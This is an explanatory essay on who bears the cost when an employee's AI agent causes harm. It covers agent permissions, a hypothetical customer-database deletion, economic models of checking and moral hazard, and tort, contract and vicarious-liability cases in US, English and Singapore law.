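# Who bears the cost when an employee's AI agent causes harm

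## Delegating work to an AI agent: who can end up paying when it goes wrong

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions to reach a goal a person has set. In an office, these are mostly routine actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, placing orders and changing records. The "AI" matters because lawyers already use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. An employee who delegates work to an AI agent (the delegating worker) saves hours. But if the AI agent deletes the wrong records or writes to the wrong client, the employer, colleagues, or people outside the firm who didn't know an AI agent was involved may bear the loss. Courts decide who bears some of these losses under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Employers' usual practices, software contracts and insurance policies determine who bears many more, and some stay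 with whoever first suffered them.

### What an AI agent does, and with whose permissions

A chatbot returns text, and nothing happens until the worker acts on it, so the worker is always the last check. That check becomes optional with an AI agent, which works in a loop: it makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as a change from "copilots" to "autopilots". *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether to look up the company's policy, and then carry on.

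A model cannot reach a customer database by itself. Anthropic lists three things that let it act: a harness (the instructions and limits it runs under), tools such as email or expense software, and an environment (the device and network it runs on). The worker often supplies the access by signing in and connecting an account. The AI agent can then do roughly what the worker can do in that account, and the database may log every change under the worker's name. The firm granted those permissions assuming that a person would use them at a person's speed.

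Workers can limit an agent's access. Anthropic's products let a user set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". But a long task can produce dozens of approval requests, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune them out.

Supervising an AI agent looks most like supervising a junior colleague, but the two differ in what happens after a mistake. A junior who wipes a database can be warned or fired, and an injured customer can sue them. That prospect makes most juniors careful before anyone checks their work, but it has no such effect on an AI agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, only a person or a body with legal capacity can be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt also points out that software does not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so fines, jail and disgrace do not deter it. Kolt adds that the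 problem is often that the AI agent lacks the competence to handle a situation, in which case no penalty would have helped.

When a worker delegates to an AI agent instead of a junior employee, injured customers have one fewer person to sue, but they probably never collected much from juniors. The bigger change is that a junior had something to lose if the work went wrong, as the manager did, and an AI agent doesn't. The worker can't make up for this by watching every step, because that would use up the time delegation was meant to save.

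### One database cleanup, from instruction to loss

In a hypothetical case, the marketing coordinator at a heating company that sells boiler service plans wants a clean customer list before Friday's mailing. Cleaning it by hand would take two days, so she connects an AI agent to the customer database through her own account and tells it to remove duplicates and inactive customers.

The AI agent easily finds 3,200 duplicates. Identifying "inactive" customers is harder because the coordinator has not defined the term. The agent settles on customers who have bought nothing for two years, which includes 1,900 households that prepaid for five years of servicing and so have had nothing to buy. It then starts requesting approval for deletions. The coordinator reads the first three requests, sees that they all concern real duplicates, and switches deletion to "always allow". Twenty minutes later,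 the agent has finished deleting records, including those of the 1,900 households.

The company's scheduling system uses the same records, so it drops the 1,900 households' winter visits. Nobody notices for three weeks, until customers start calling. IT staff restore an old backup and re-enter three weeks of newer bookings by hand, working some evenings unpaid. The company refunds angry customers. In one house, the unserviced boiler fails during a freeze, a pipe bursts, and the kitchen floods, at a cost of $15,000.

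The underlying problem in this story is task underspecification, a term Gabison and Xian (2025) use in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Every instruction leaves gaps because it is impractical to write down every contingency in advance. No hacker was involved, and the software did not malfunction in any ordinary sense. A human assistant who knew the business might have stopped at the prepaid plans, and a well-designed AI agent might also have stopped there and asked what to do.

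### Who is hit first and who pays in the end

Six parties could bear part of the cost. Here, "outsider" means anyone harmed other than the firm or its employee, and "vendor" means the company that supplies the AI agent or the model or service it runs on.

| Possible payer | What lands there first | Where the cost may go next |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating worker | Hours of repair, blame, perhaps the job | To the firm, if it absorbs the mistake and moves on |
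| Coworkers | Late evenings, angry calls | To the firm, if it pays overtime |
| Firm | Refunds, wages, lost renewals | To its insurer or the vendor, or into prices |
| Outsiders | Missed visits, a flooded kitchen | To the firm or an insurer, if they claim |
| Vendor | Usually nothing | Stays with the vendor only if a contract or a court puts some of the loss there |
| Insurer | Nothing until a claim arrives | Back to policyholders through premiums |

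In the case of the flooded kitchen, the householder bears the loss first, but others may end up paying. Her home insurer may pay for the repairs and then demand the money from the heating company. That company's own insurer may cover the demand above a deductible and raise the premium next year. By then most of the $15,000 has reached the company. But if the householder has no insurance and never learns why the technician failed to come, she bears the loss herself. The other customers, who each lost an hour on the telephone, will almost certainly never claim.

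Whether a claim succeeds depends partly on the liability rule. Under negligence, the householder would have to show that somebody caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. Vicarious liability, which US lawyers call respondeat superior, makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer was careful. The AI agent is not an employee, so a conventional vicarious liability claim would depend on whether the coordinator was careless to click "always allow" after reading three requests. Gabison and Xian describe two further claims based on the firm's own conduct, which are negligent selection (choosing an AI agent without reasonable inquiry) and negligent supervision.

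The vendor can also face claims, but lawyers disagree about which liability rule applies. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable practice.

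An old principle from the economics of law places the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian note that this often favors holding the vendor liable, because users may be unable to spot a defect, let alone repair it. Vendors can answer that they do not know what their customers will connect the agent to. Both points have some force in the heating case, but the least costly precautions were available inside the company. It could have blocked bulk deletion from marketing accounts, and the coordinator could have spent five minutes reading the list. So the principle seems unlikely to place every loss an AI agent causes on the same party.

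### Two shifts

An externalized loss is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the one who chose the risk. Whether a loss is externalized therefore depends on whose choice we are considering. The refunds are external to the coordinator, who does not pay them, but not to the company, which let her connect the AI agent and does pay them. If nobody compensates the householder for the flood, that loss is external to both the coordinator and the company.

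Loss therefore shifts in two ways, from the worker to the firm and from the firm to outside parties. Either shift can occur alone. When a company compensates every customer in full and never asks which employee did what, loss moves only from the worker to the firm. If a self-employed bookkeeper's AI agent misfiles a client's taxes and the bookkeeper never fully compensates the client, only the second shift occurs.

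The distinction matters because it affects who has a reason to act. After the first shift, the loss falls on an organization that can restrict permissions, require backups and discipline people, and that has a motive to do so, even if it does it badly. After the second, nobody who controls the AI agent bears the loss. Coworkers don't fit neatly into either case. When they work unpaid evenings, the loss stays inside the firm but never appears in its accounts, so management can overlook it almost as easily as the hours its customers lost.

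Either shift can produce moral hazard, which means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. Care includes anything the worker or firm does to prevent harm, such as checking the agent's work, limiting its permissions, testing it and keeping backups. The simplest worry is that a worker who keeps all the saved time but bears a small fraction of the expected loss will check too little. This prediction is based on incentives, but pride, habits and bosses can also affect how much people check.

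### How common the practice is

Nobody publishes a good count of employees who delegate work to AI agents. The broadest available figures cover AI use of any kind, and others cover narrower categories of use.

The Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of US establishments use AI. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable. Employees report wider use. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees in August used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Part of the gap between the two surveys is probably because a corner shop and a large office each count as one establishment, though the office has far more workers. Only 26% of employees told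 Gallup that their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI.

AI saves workers time, but unevenly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup article from November, found that frequent AI users report spending less time searching and writing. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and save an hour or more a week. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of the hours saved.

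Fewer workers delegate whole tasks to AI. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Twenty percent said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give a coworker or contractor. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but the survey can't show whether they checked lightly or checked carefully and found little to fix. It also covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots. The only figure specific to AI agents comes from a commercial firm, Section. In *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), 16% of workers say they use the agentic tools they have access to, but fewer than 10% could say even roughly what an AI agent is, so many may have misjudged whether they use one.

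Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 actions by AI agents running on the company's models. Nearly half were in software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the sampled actions. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and some of those may have been tests. In the company's coding product, new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a different style of supervision rather than a lack of it. The data come from a single vendor, end in early 2026, and rely on classifications by Anthropic's own model.

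### How poorly anyone counts the harm

Much less is recorded about what goes wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, gathers its entries from news coverage, and TIME noted that its rising totals partly reflect growing media attention. The incident monitor behind the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also draws on the press. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July, including 11 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of those 11 concern alleged criminals who used AI as a tool, rather than an employee's AI agent causing harm. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating the groupings as measures of frequency, since they depend partly on what the editors happened to research.

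A catalogue compiled from news reports will miss the heating company's case, because the firm has good reason to keep quiet and a cancelled boiler visit isn't newsworthy.

Most larger tallies come from companies that sell protection. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian, which is a reason to check how the company chose its cases before relying on the total. Neither 11 nor 188 can be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many actions AI agents took over the same period.

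Better counting would have to start with the records firms keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an AI agent used, and give them to investigators on request. At the heating company, a log that recorded only the coordinator's account name would not show whether she or the AI agent had deleted the 1,900 households.

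## Why a worker who bears little of the loss checks too little

Checking an AI agent's work takes time, but skipping the check risks an accident that someone else may pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the best level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss, which is the size of the loss times its probability. For a worker who delegates to an agent, this sum gives the amount of checking that would be best overall. It also gives the smaller amount the worker will choose when they count only the part of the loss they bear, and it predicts which jobs they will hand over.

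### How much checking is enough

Suppose the worker spends x hours checking, and each hour is worth w dollars. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra hour reduces it by less than the one before, because the first checks catch the obvious mistakes. If an accident costs L dollars, the total expected cost to everyone is wx + p(x)L.

One more minute of checking pays for itself if it prevents more expected loss than the minute is worth. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

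−p′(x)L = w

The term p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes with more checking. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a reduction in risk. A worker who bears only a share s of the loss does the same sum with a smaller loss in it, and stops where

−p′(x)sL = w

Whenever s is below 1, the worker stops checking too early, even though the worker in this model knows the odds exactly and is neither lazy nor forgetful.

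In a hypothetical example, a billing clerk at the same heating company spends three hours a month emailing statements to customers. An AI agent can do it in minutes, which saves him time worth $180 at $60 an hour. But it sometimes attaches the wrong files, and if customers' bank details reach strangers, the resulting fraud costs $200,000. Without checking, the probability of this fraud is 2% in each monthly run. Each hour of checking cuts the remaining risk by about 86%, so the probability after x hours is p(x) = 0.02e^(−2x). The example assumes the job is safe when he does it by hand.

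If the clerk bore the whole loss, he would check for about 2.4 hours. That would cost $147 of his time and leave an expected loss of $30, for a total of $177. Delegation saves $180, so it would barely be worth doing.

If an accident would cost him only $10,000, perhaps in lost pay while he looks for another job, his share of the loss is 5%. He checks for about 0.95 hours, which costs $57, and leaves an expected loss of $600, of which he bears $30. The total of checking costs and expected loss rises to $657. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

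| Clerk's share of the loss | Hours of checking | Chance of an accident | Checking plus expected loss | Clerk's gain from delegating | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 0.015% | $177 | $3 | $3 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.03% | $186 | $24 | −$6 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.075% | $249 | $51 | −$69 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.3% | $657 | $93 | −$477 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 1.5% | $3,009 | $141 | −$2,829 |
| 0% | 0 | 2% | $4,000 | $180 | −$3,820 |

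The total rises mostly when the clerk's share of the loss is already small. A clerk who bears half the loss checks almost as much as one who bears all of it, and the total is only $9 higher. Cutting the clerk's share from 5% to 1% adds more than $2,300. The exact figures depend on the formula for p(x), but the pattern suggests that a firm can get most of the checking it wants without putting the whole loss on the worker.

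Courts sometimes reason in a similar way, using the Learned Hand test, under which a person is negligent only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm (Herbosch, 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*). The clerk with a 5% share of the loss would be negligent under this test, because checking for 2.4 hours instead of 0.95 would have cost $90 and cut the expected loss by $570.

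### Too much delegation as well as too little care

The clerk also delegates jobs he should keep. If he bears 5% of the loss, delegating saves him $180, while checking costs him $57 and his share of the expected loss is $30. He gains $93, but the full expected loss is $600, so delegating leaves everyone, including him, $477 worse off in total.

He would delegate any job with the same risk if it saved him more than $87, or about an hour and a half. Given how little he checks, delegating produces a net gain overall only if the job saves $657, or about 11 hours. He delegates every job between those two amounts at a net loss. Some of those jobs would be worth delegating if he checked them properly. But those that save less than about three hours would not be worth delegating however well he checked, so telling him to check more would not prevent all the losses.

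Shavell separates these two problems for the same reason. In his example, a power company with too little at stake may build a nuclear plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. The worker can do a job by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it and not check. Delegation can leave the worker better off and the employer worse off even when the worker judges everything correctly. In the model's basic version, workers do best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small change in circumstances can make someone switch abruptly from manual work to delegation. A more capable AI can therefore make some people's work worse, because people who are bad at checking may start to delegate. The switch is more gradual if heavy delegation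 has growing drawbacks of its own, but the worker's and employer's interests still conflict.

Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases to show how real data could be put into the model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and did so in 15. This fits the prediction that the person saves time and the result gets worse, but the drop in accuracy is only two cases, and they present the example as an illustration rather than a test.

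This assumes that the worker benefits from the time he saves. If a manager fills the clerk's three free hours with other work, the firm gets most of the $180 and the clerk has much less reason to delegate. And if the firm pays him to check and lets him take as long as he needs, he loses nothing by checking. But he again has a reason to skimp if the manager judges him by how much work he finishes, because careful checking then makes him look slow. So the model fits best where workers can keep the time they save, or where the firm rewards speed.

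### Why the worker can't simply pay for everything

Setting s = 1 would solve this in theory, but the clerk would then face a 1-in-6,700 chance every month of owing $200,000, in return for a gain of $3. Most people would refuse, and they might also refuse when delegation was clearly worthwhile. If the AI agent saved five hours instead of three, careful delegation would be worth $123, but a clerk who could lose his house might still do the job by hand or demand higher pay for taking the risk.

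Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studies this trade-off between incentives and insurance. In his model, the employer sees the result of the work but not the effort, and the result depends partly on luck. The employer can solve the problem by passing all the risk to the worker if the worker does not mind bearing it. With a worker who dislikes risk, the best contract has to give up some insurance to preserve some incentive, which leaves the two sides jointly worse off than if the employer could see the effort.

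In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks. If his employer could see that effort, they would pay him a flat wage. Because they can't, they have to pay him more the longer the machine runs, so he earns very little if it breaks at once, even if he did everything right. With Holmstrom's numbers, he puts in half as much effort as he would if the employer could see it, and the combined benefit to both sides is a quarter lower.

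The same reasoning explains why accident insurance has deductibles. The policyholder pays the first part of any loss, and so has a reason to be careful, while the insurer covers much of the rest. This suggests that the clerk should bear part of the loss, but not all of it.

Even if the clerk accepted the whole risk, he probably couldn't pay. Someone is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. So if the clerk owns $10,000 and the law makes him liable for the full $200,000, he bears only 5% of the loss. He checks for 0.95 hours, the same as before the law made him liable for all of it.

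Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because enough care removes liability altogether under negligence but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability. Suppose a court could see exactly how long the clerk had checked and required 2.4 hours. He would meet that standard if he owned about $74,000, but under strict liability he would take the same care only if he owned $200,000. With $10,000, he would still choose to be negligent, because 2.4 hours of checking costs him $147, more than the $87 he expects to lose in time and damages if he checks less.

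Liability insurance could cover the damages a person can't pay, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. For Shavell's person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward $70,000 of damages that the victim would otherwise have borne. The law could make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can see how careful each customer is and set the premium to match. If it can't, a fully insured person has no financial reason to take care.

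Another option is to let people do something risky only if they have enough money to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can wrongly shut out people with few assets. In an office, a rule like this would allow only employees with enough money to use AI agents.

### What changes when the employer is liable

The economic case for vicarious liability starts from the fact that the heating company probably has more money than its clerk. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the field, credits the basic analysis to Kornhauser and Sykes in the early 1980s. They ask why it matters whether the law holds the firm or the employee liable, since the two can agree between themselves who will pay for accidents. It would hardly matter if the employee could pay in full and such agreements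 cost nothing to make and enforce, but employees often can't pay, and few firms will negotiate over every possible accident.

Sykes points out in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that a firm can profit when an employee can't pay for the harm he causes. If only the clerk is liable and he owns $10,000, each monthly run leaves customers with $570 of expected loss that neither he nor the firm will pay. The firm therefore has no reason to ask for more checking. Billing in this way also looks cheaper than it is, so the firm does more of it. Holding the firm liable adds the $570 to its costs.

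If the firm can cheaply observe how carefully people work, Sykes argues, it can order the right amount of checking and reward or dismiss workers depending on whether they do it. The penalty for checking too little can be small because it is certain. The clerk with a 5% share saves himself about $61 by checking for 0.95 hours instead of 2.4. If the firm will always notice, a $62 fine is enough to make him check for the full 2.4 hours, but if it notices only accidents, an accident would have to cost him $200,000 to have the same effect. The small fine also exposes him to no risk, since he can be certain of avoiding it by doing the work.

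The firm could also change the job by letting the AI agent draft the emails but not send them, or by keeping bank details out of the statements so that a wrong attachment does little harm. Neither precaution relies on the clerk staying alert. Kraakman notes that firms may know more than their employees about the risks and may be better able to reorganize work to reduce them. They may also judge an employee's conduct more accurately than a court would.

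Another problem, which Kornhauser called "multiple agents", arises when any of several employees might have caused the harm. A customer whose bank details have leaked may not know who sent the email. If the firm is liable, the customer doesn't need to find out, and the firm has a reason to and can check its own records. An AI agent working through the clerk's account makes it harder for the customer, and possibly the firm, to identify who was responsible.

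A firm that cannot observe the clerk's checking can still count its losses. His monthly delegation costs the firm $570 in expected claims, while he keeps the time he saves. A liable firm would soon see a reason to ban the delegation. A ban also gives up the $3 that careful delegation would have earned, but it leaves everyone together $477 better off than letting the clerk decide.

### When the firm can't see who is careful

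Employer liability works less well when the firm learns about carelessness only from accidents. The firm then has to base rewards and penalties on whether an accident happens. It can't further penalize a clerk who would already lose all his savings in an accident, so it can only offer him more pay if none happens.

Sykes thinks employer liability could even backfire. It makes each employee more expensive, so wages may fall, and a worse-paid employee has less to lose. Kornhauser disagreed, arguing that if the firm could have paid less, it would already have done so. Sykes replied that this assumes employees have no bargaining power and that the supply of workers responds without limit to small changes in pay. He expects the effect to be small in any case. He adds that firms have an advantage over courts, which can only award damages equal to the loss. A firm can punish a small accident more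 heavily than the harm alone would justify, for instance by treating one harmless misdirected statement as a serious warning.

Economists who study contracts use "limited liability" to mean that a worker's pay cannot fall below a floor. This use of the term has nothing to do with shareholders. An employer can withhold a bonus but can't send the worker a bill. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) sets the floor at zero and examines how AI affects effort.

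In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds with probability q. The employer sees only success or failure. It does best by paying nothing for failure, so the whole incentive has to come from the pay for success. If careful work costs the worker c_H in effort and careless work costs c_L, the worker will be careful only if success pays at least

(c_H − c_L) / (1 − q)

Suppose careful work costs the worker $50 of effort, careless work costs $30, and careless work succeeds 90% of the time. To get careful work, the employer must pay $200 for success. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only somewhat easier. If the cost of careless work falls to $10 and the cost of careful work to $40, the pay needed for careful work rises to $300. At the old rate of $200, a careful worker would come out $160 ahead and a careless one $170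 ahead on average.

The employer may then stop asking for careful work. Suppose success is worth $1,000 and the worker could come out $100 ahead in another job. Before AI, the employer does best by paying $200 for careful work, which leaves it $800. With AI, careful work would leave it $700, while careless work at a flat wage of $110 leaves it $790, so it accepts careless work. The employer loses $10 from the change, and the worker loses $50, coming out $100 ahead instead of $150.

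Workers use AI even when both they and the employer end up losing, partly because the employer may not get to choose. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees' use of personal AI tools was far more widespread. A worker who quietly starts using AI gains at first and loses only when the employer redesigns the job.

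The result depends on AI helping more with passable work than with careful work. Fahn and colleagues cite several studies of writing and customer support as evidence for this. The assumption could fail for a job where AI also makes checking much easier, for example by listing every attachment that doesn't match its recipient.

### Why a better AI agent can get less checking

The incentive problem gets harder to solve as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a new version of the AI agent cuts the risk of an accident when the clerk doesn't check from 2% to 0.2%. The best amount of checking falls to about 1.3 hours, but a clerk who bears 5% of the loss stops checking. He would check for 0.95 hours, as he did before, only if an accident cost him $100,000 instead of $10,000.

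Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the work turns out to be correct, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a simple bonus for each correct answer, the required pay grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. More elaborate bonuses may slow this growth but can't stop it. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make human overseers harder and more expensive to motivate, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

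A better AI agent can still lower the total cost of checking and losses, even if the clerk stops checking. In this example, the total falls from $657 under the older version to $400, all of it expected loss. But the firm becomes less able to get extra safety by paying for results.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes. By paying these bonuses, the firm learns how carefully people are checking. The researchers designed this for tasks such as labeling data, where a missed error doesn't need immediate correction. With an AI agent that emails customers, the firm would also need a way to stop a planted mistake before it went out.

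Holmstrom proves that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if they build it into the contract. Even a simple record of which statements the clerk opened before approving them would count, although he could open a file without reading it. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes workers in their model more likely to check what they delegate.

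Firms don't always want such records. Under ordinary vicarious liability, the firm usually pays only if its employee was careless, and a log showing that the clerk approved 400 emails in two minutes is good evidence of carelessness. Kraakman describes several studies which conclude that a firm may monitor too little, or keep what it finds to itself, because monitoring helps the firm prevent harm but can also help a victim win. One proposed remedy is to hold the firm liable whether or not the employee was careless, which weakens the motive to hide the evidence but doesn't remove it.

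### When the firm can't pay either

The firm may itself be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay a claim in full. A two-person bookkeeping business with $50,000 in assets and no insurance can lose at most a quarter of a $200,000 claim. Even if it could watch its clerk perfectly, it would want about 1.75 hours of checking instead of 2.4, and it would delegate jobs that a richer firm would not. Larger firms can reach the same limit if an AI agent repeats one mistake across enough accounts. A company with $5 million in assets can lose no more from a $20 million leak than from a $5 million one.

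## Harm to outsiders: when the employer pays and when the victim does

Most employers could pay for one flooded kitchen, but whether the heating company in the earlier example has to depends on what the householder can prove. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so she needs to show that a person or company did something wrong, or that the heating company broke a promise.

### What an outsider has to prove

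Under vicarious liability, even a careful employer must pay, but only if the outsider proves that an employee committed a wrong within the scope of employment and that the wrong caused a loss the law compensates.

The wrong is usually negligence, which courts judge by what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Being new to AI agents does not excuse the marketing coordinator. She read three of the 1,900 deletion requests and approved the rest without reading them, which a court could easily find careless. But the householder must also show that more care would have prevented the flood. If each request gave only a customer number and the date of the last purchase, a coordinator who read them all might still have approved every one. The householder would then have to argue that a careful coordinator would have asked the agent how it defined "inactive".

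A claim can also fail because of the type of loss. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but they are much less willing to compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss, and they rarely award anything for wasted time or annoyance. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent sends a delivery driver to the wrong city, and the next shop on the driver's round loses a day's sales. The shop probably has no negligence claim against the wholesaler, however careless the wholesaler's staff were. There are exceptions, mostly for people who relied on someone's advice or expertise, and the rules vary by country and state. The limit matters because office AI agents mostly handle records, messages and money, so the harm they do is often financial.

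### Approved, unapproved and private use

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or otherwise act under the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve the employer at all. English courts similarly ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the employee's assigned work.

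Deciding who pays is easier when the employer approved the AI agent. The heating company let the coordinator connect the agent, and cleaning customer lists is part of her job, so the dispute will be over whether she was careless.

Now suppose the company had banned outside AI tools, and the coordinator connected one she pays for herself. The ban wouldn't protect the company from outsiders' claims, though it may affect what the company can do to her afterward. Courts have long rejected the defense that the employer had forbidden the conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One of them pulled across the road to block a rival and damaged its bus. The company had to pay because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it in a forbidden way. A coordinator who cleans the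 customer list with a forbidden tool is in much the same position. Her breach of the policy may even help the householder's claim, since connecting an untested tool to customer records against instructions is itself some evidence of carelessness.

The company has a better argument if the employee went beyond her job as well as breaking the rule, for instance by having the AI agent reprice contracts in a finance system she had no work reason to use.

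Private use usually falls outside the scope of employment, even on a work laptop during working hours. If the coordinator's AI agent crashes a small ticket seller's website while buying concert tickets for her to resell, she was not acting for the heating company. The UK Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor whose job included sending payroll data to the company's outside auditors posted the data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An employer can still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it gave the employee far more access than the job required.

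Liability is harder to assign when an employee uses the same AI agent for work and private tasks. Suppose the coordinator asks it to find her a dentist's appointment on Thursday, and it makes room by cancelling a customer's boiler visit in her work calendar. Her purpose was private, but the agent caused the harm through access that the company gave her for work. The *Restatement* test depends on what the employee intended to do, and she never intended to affect the visit.

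### When the outsider is a customer

A customer can also sue for breach of contract. The heating company sold winter visits and failed to provide them, which is a breach whether the coordinator, the AI agent or a faulty disk lost the record. The householder doesn't have to prove that an employee was careless. She would easily recover the price of the visit. Recovering the cost of the damage to her kitchen is less certain, because it depends on whether the company could have foreseen that kind of damage when it sold the plan, and on what the contract excludes. Consumer law limits the exclusions the company can write into the contract.

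Customers can also hold a firm to what its system told them. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy actually required him to ask before flying. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct page. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

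Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements to people who reasonably rely on them, although his case is often described as a contract case. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It didn't look closely at how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline offered no evidence about that. So the decision leaves open whether a firm would be liable if it could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully, but the chatbot still gave a customer a wrong answer.

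A Singapore case shows how strictly contract law can bind a firm to what software does. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so, even though no human had chosen the price. The trading programs followed fixed rules, so the judges looked at what their programmer had known. This test is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may settle on a price its developer never considered.

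A contract does not protect people outside it. Suppose the water from the burst pipe also ran through the wall into the house next door. The same mistake soaked the neighbor's floor, but she never bought a service plan, so she can recover from the heating company only if she proves that somebody was careless.

### What English lawyers make of it

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and four other barristers, is the fullest recent treatment of the neighbor's problem. It sets out how English law applies when someone unintentionally causes harm through AI. The barristers wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The Taskforce published the final version, which lawyers call the Legal Statement, on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability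 for AI harms* (2026). It doesn't bind any court, but Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The drafters reason that an AI is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong, so there is no wrong by the AI for which the employer could be vicariously liable. If an employee was negligent in using the AI, however, the employer is liable in the ordinary way. Whittaker summarizes the analysis as the same as for anything else that staff do or fail to do.

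The drafters see no obstacle to applying negligence to AI either. They expect a careless user to be liable for foreseeable harm, and the developer of an application built for a narrow purpose probably would be too. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. The neighbor therefore has a much easier case against the heating company and its coordinator than against the company that trained the model.

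Someone who owes a non-delegable duty remains responsible for it even after hiring someone else to do the work. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence even if it had chosen the contractor carefully.

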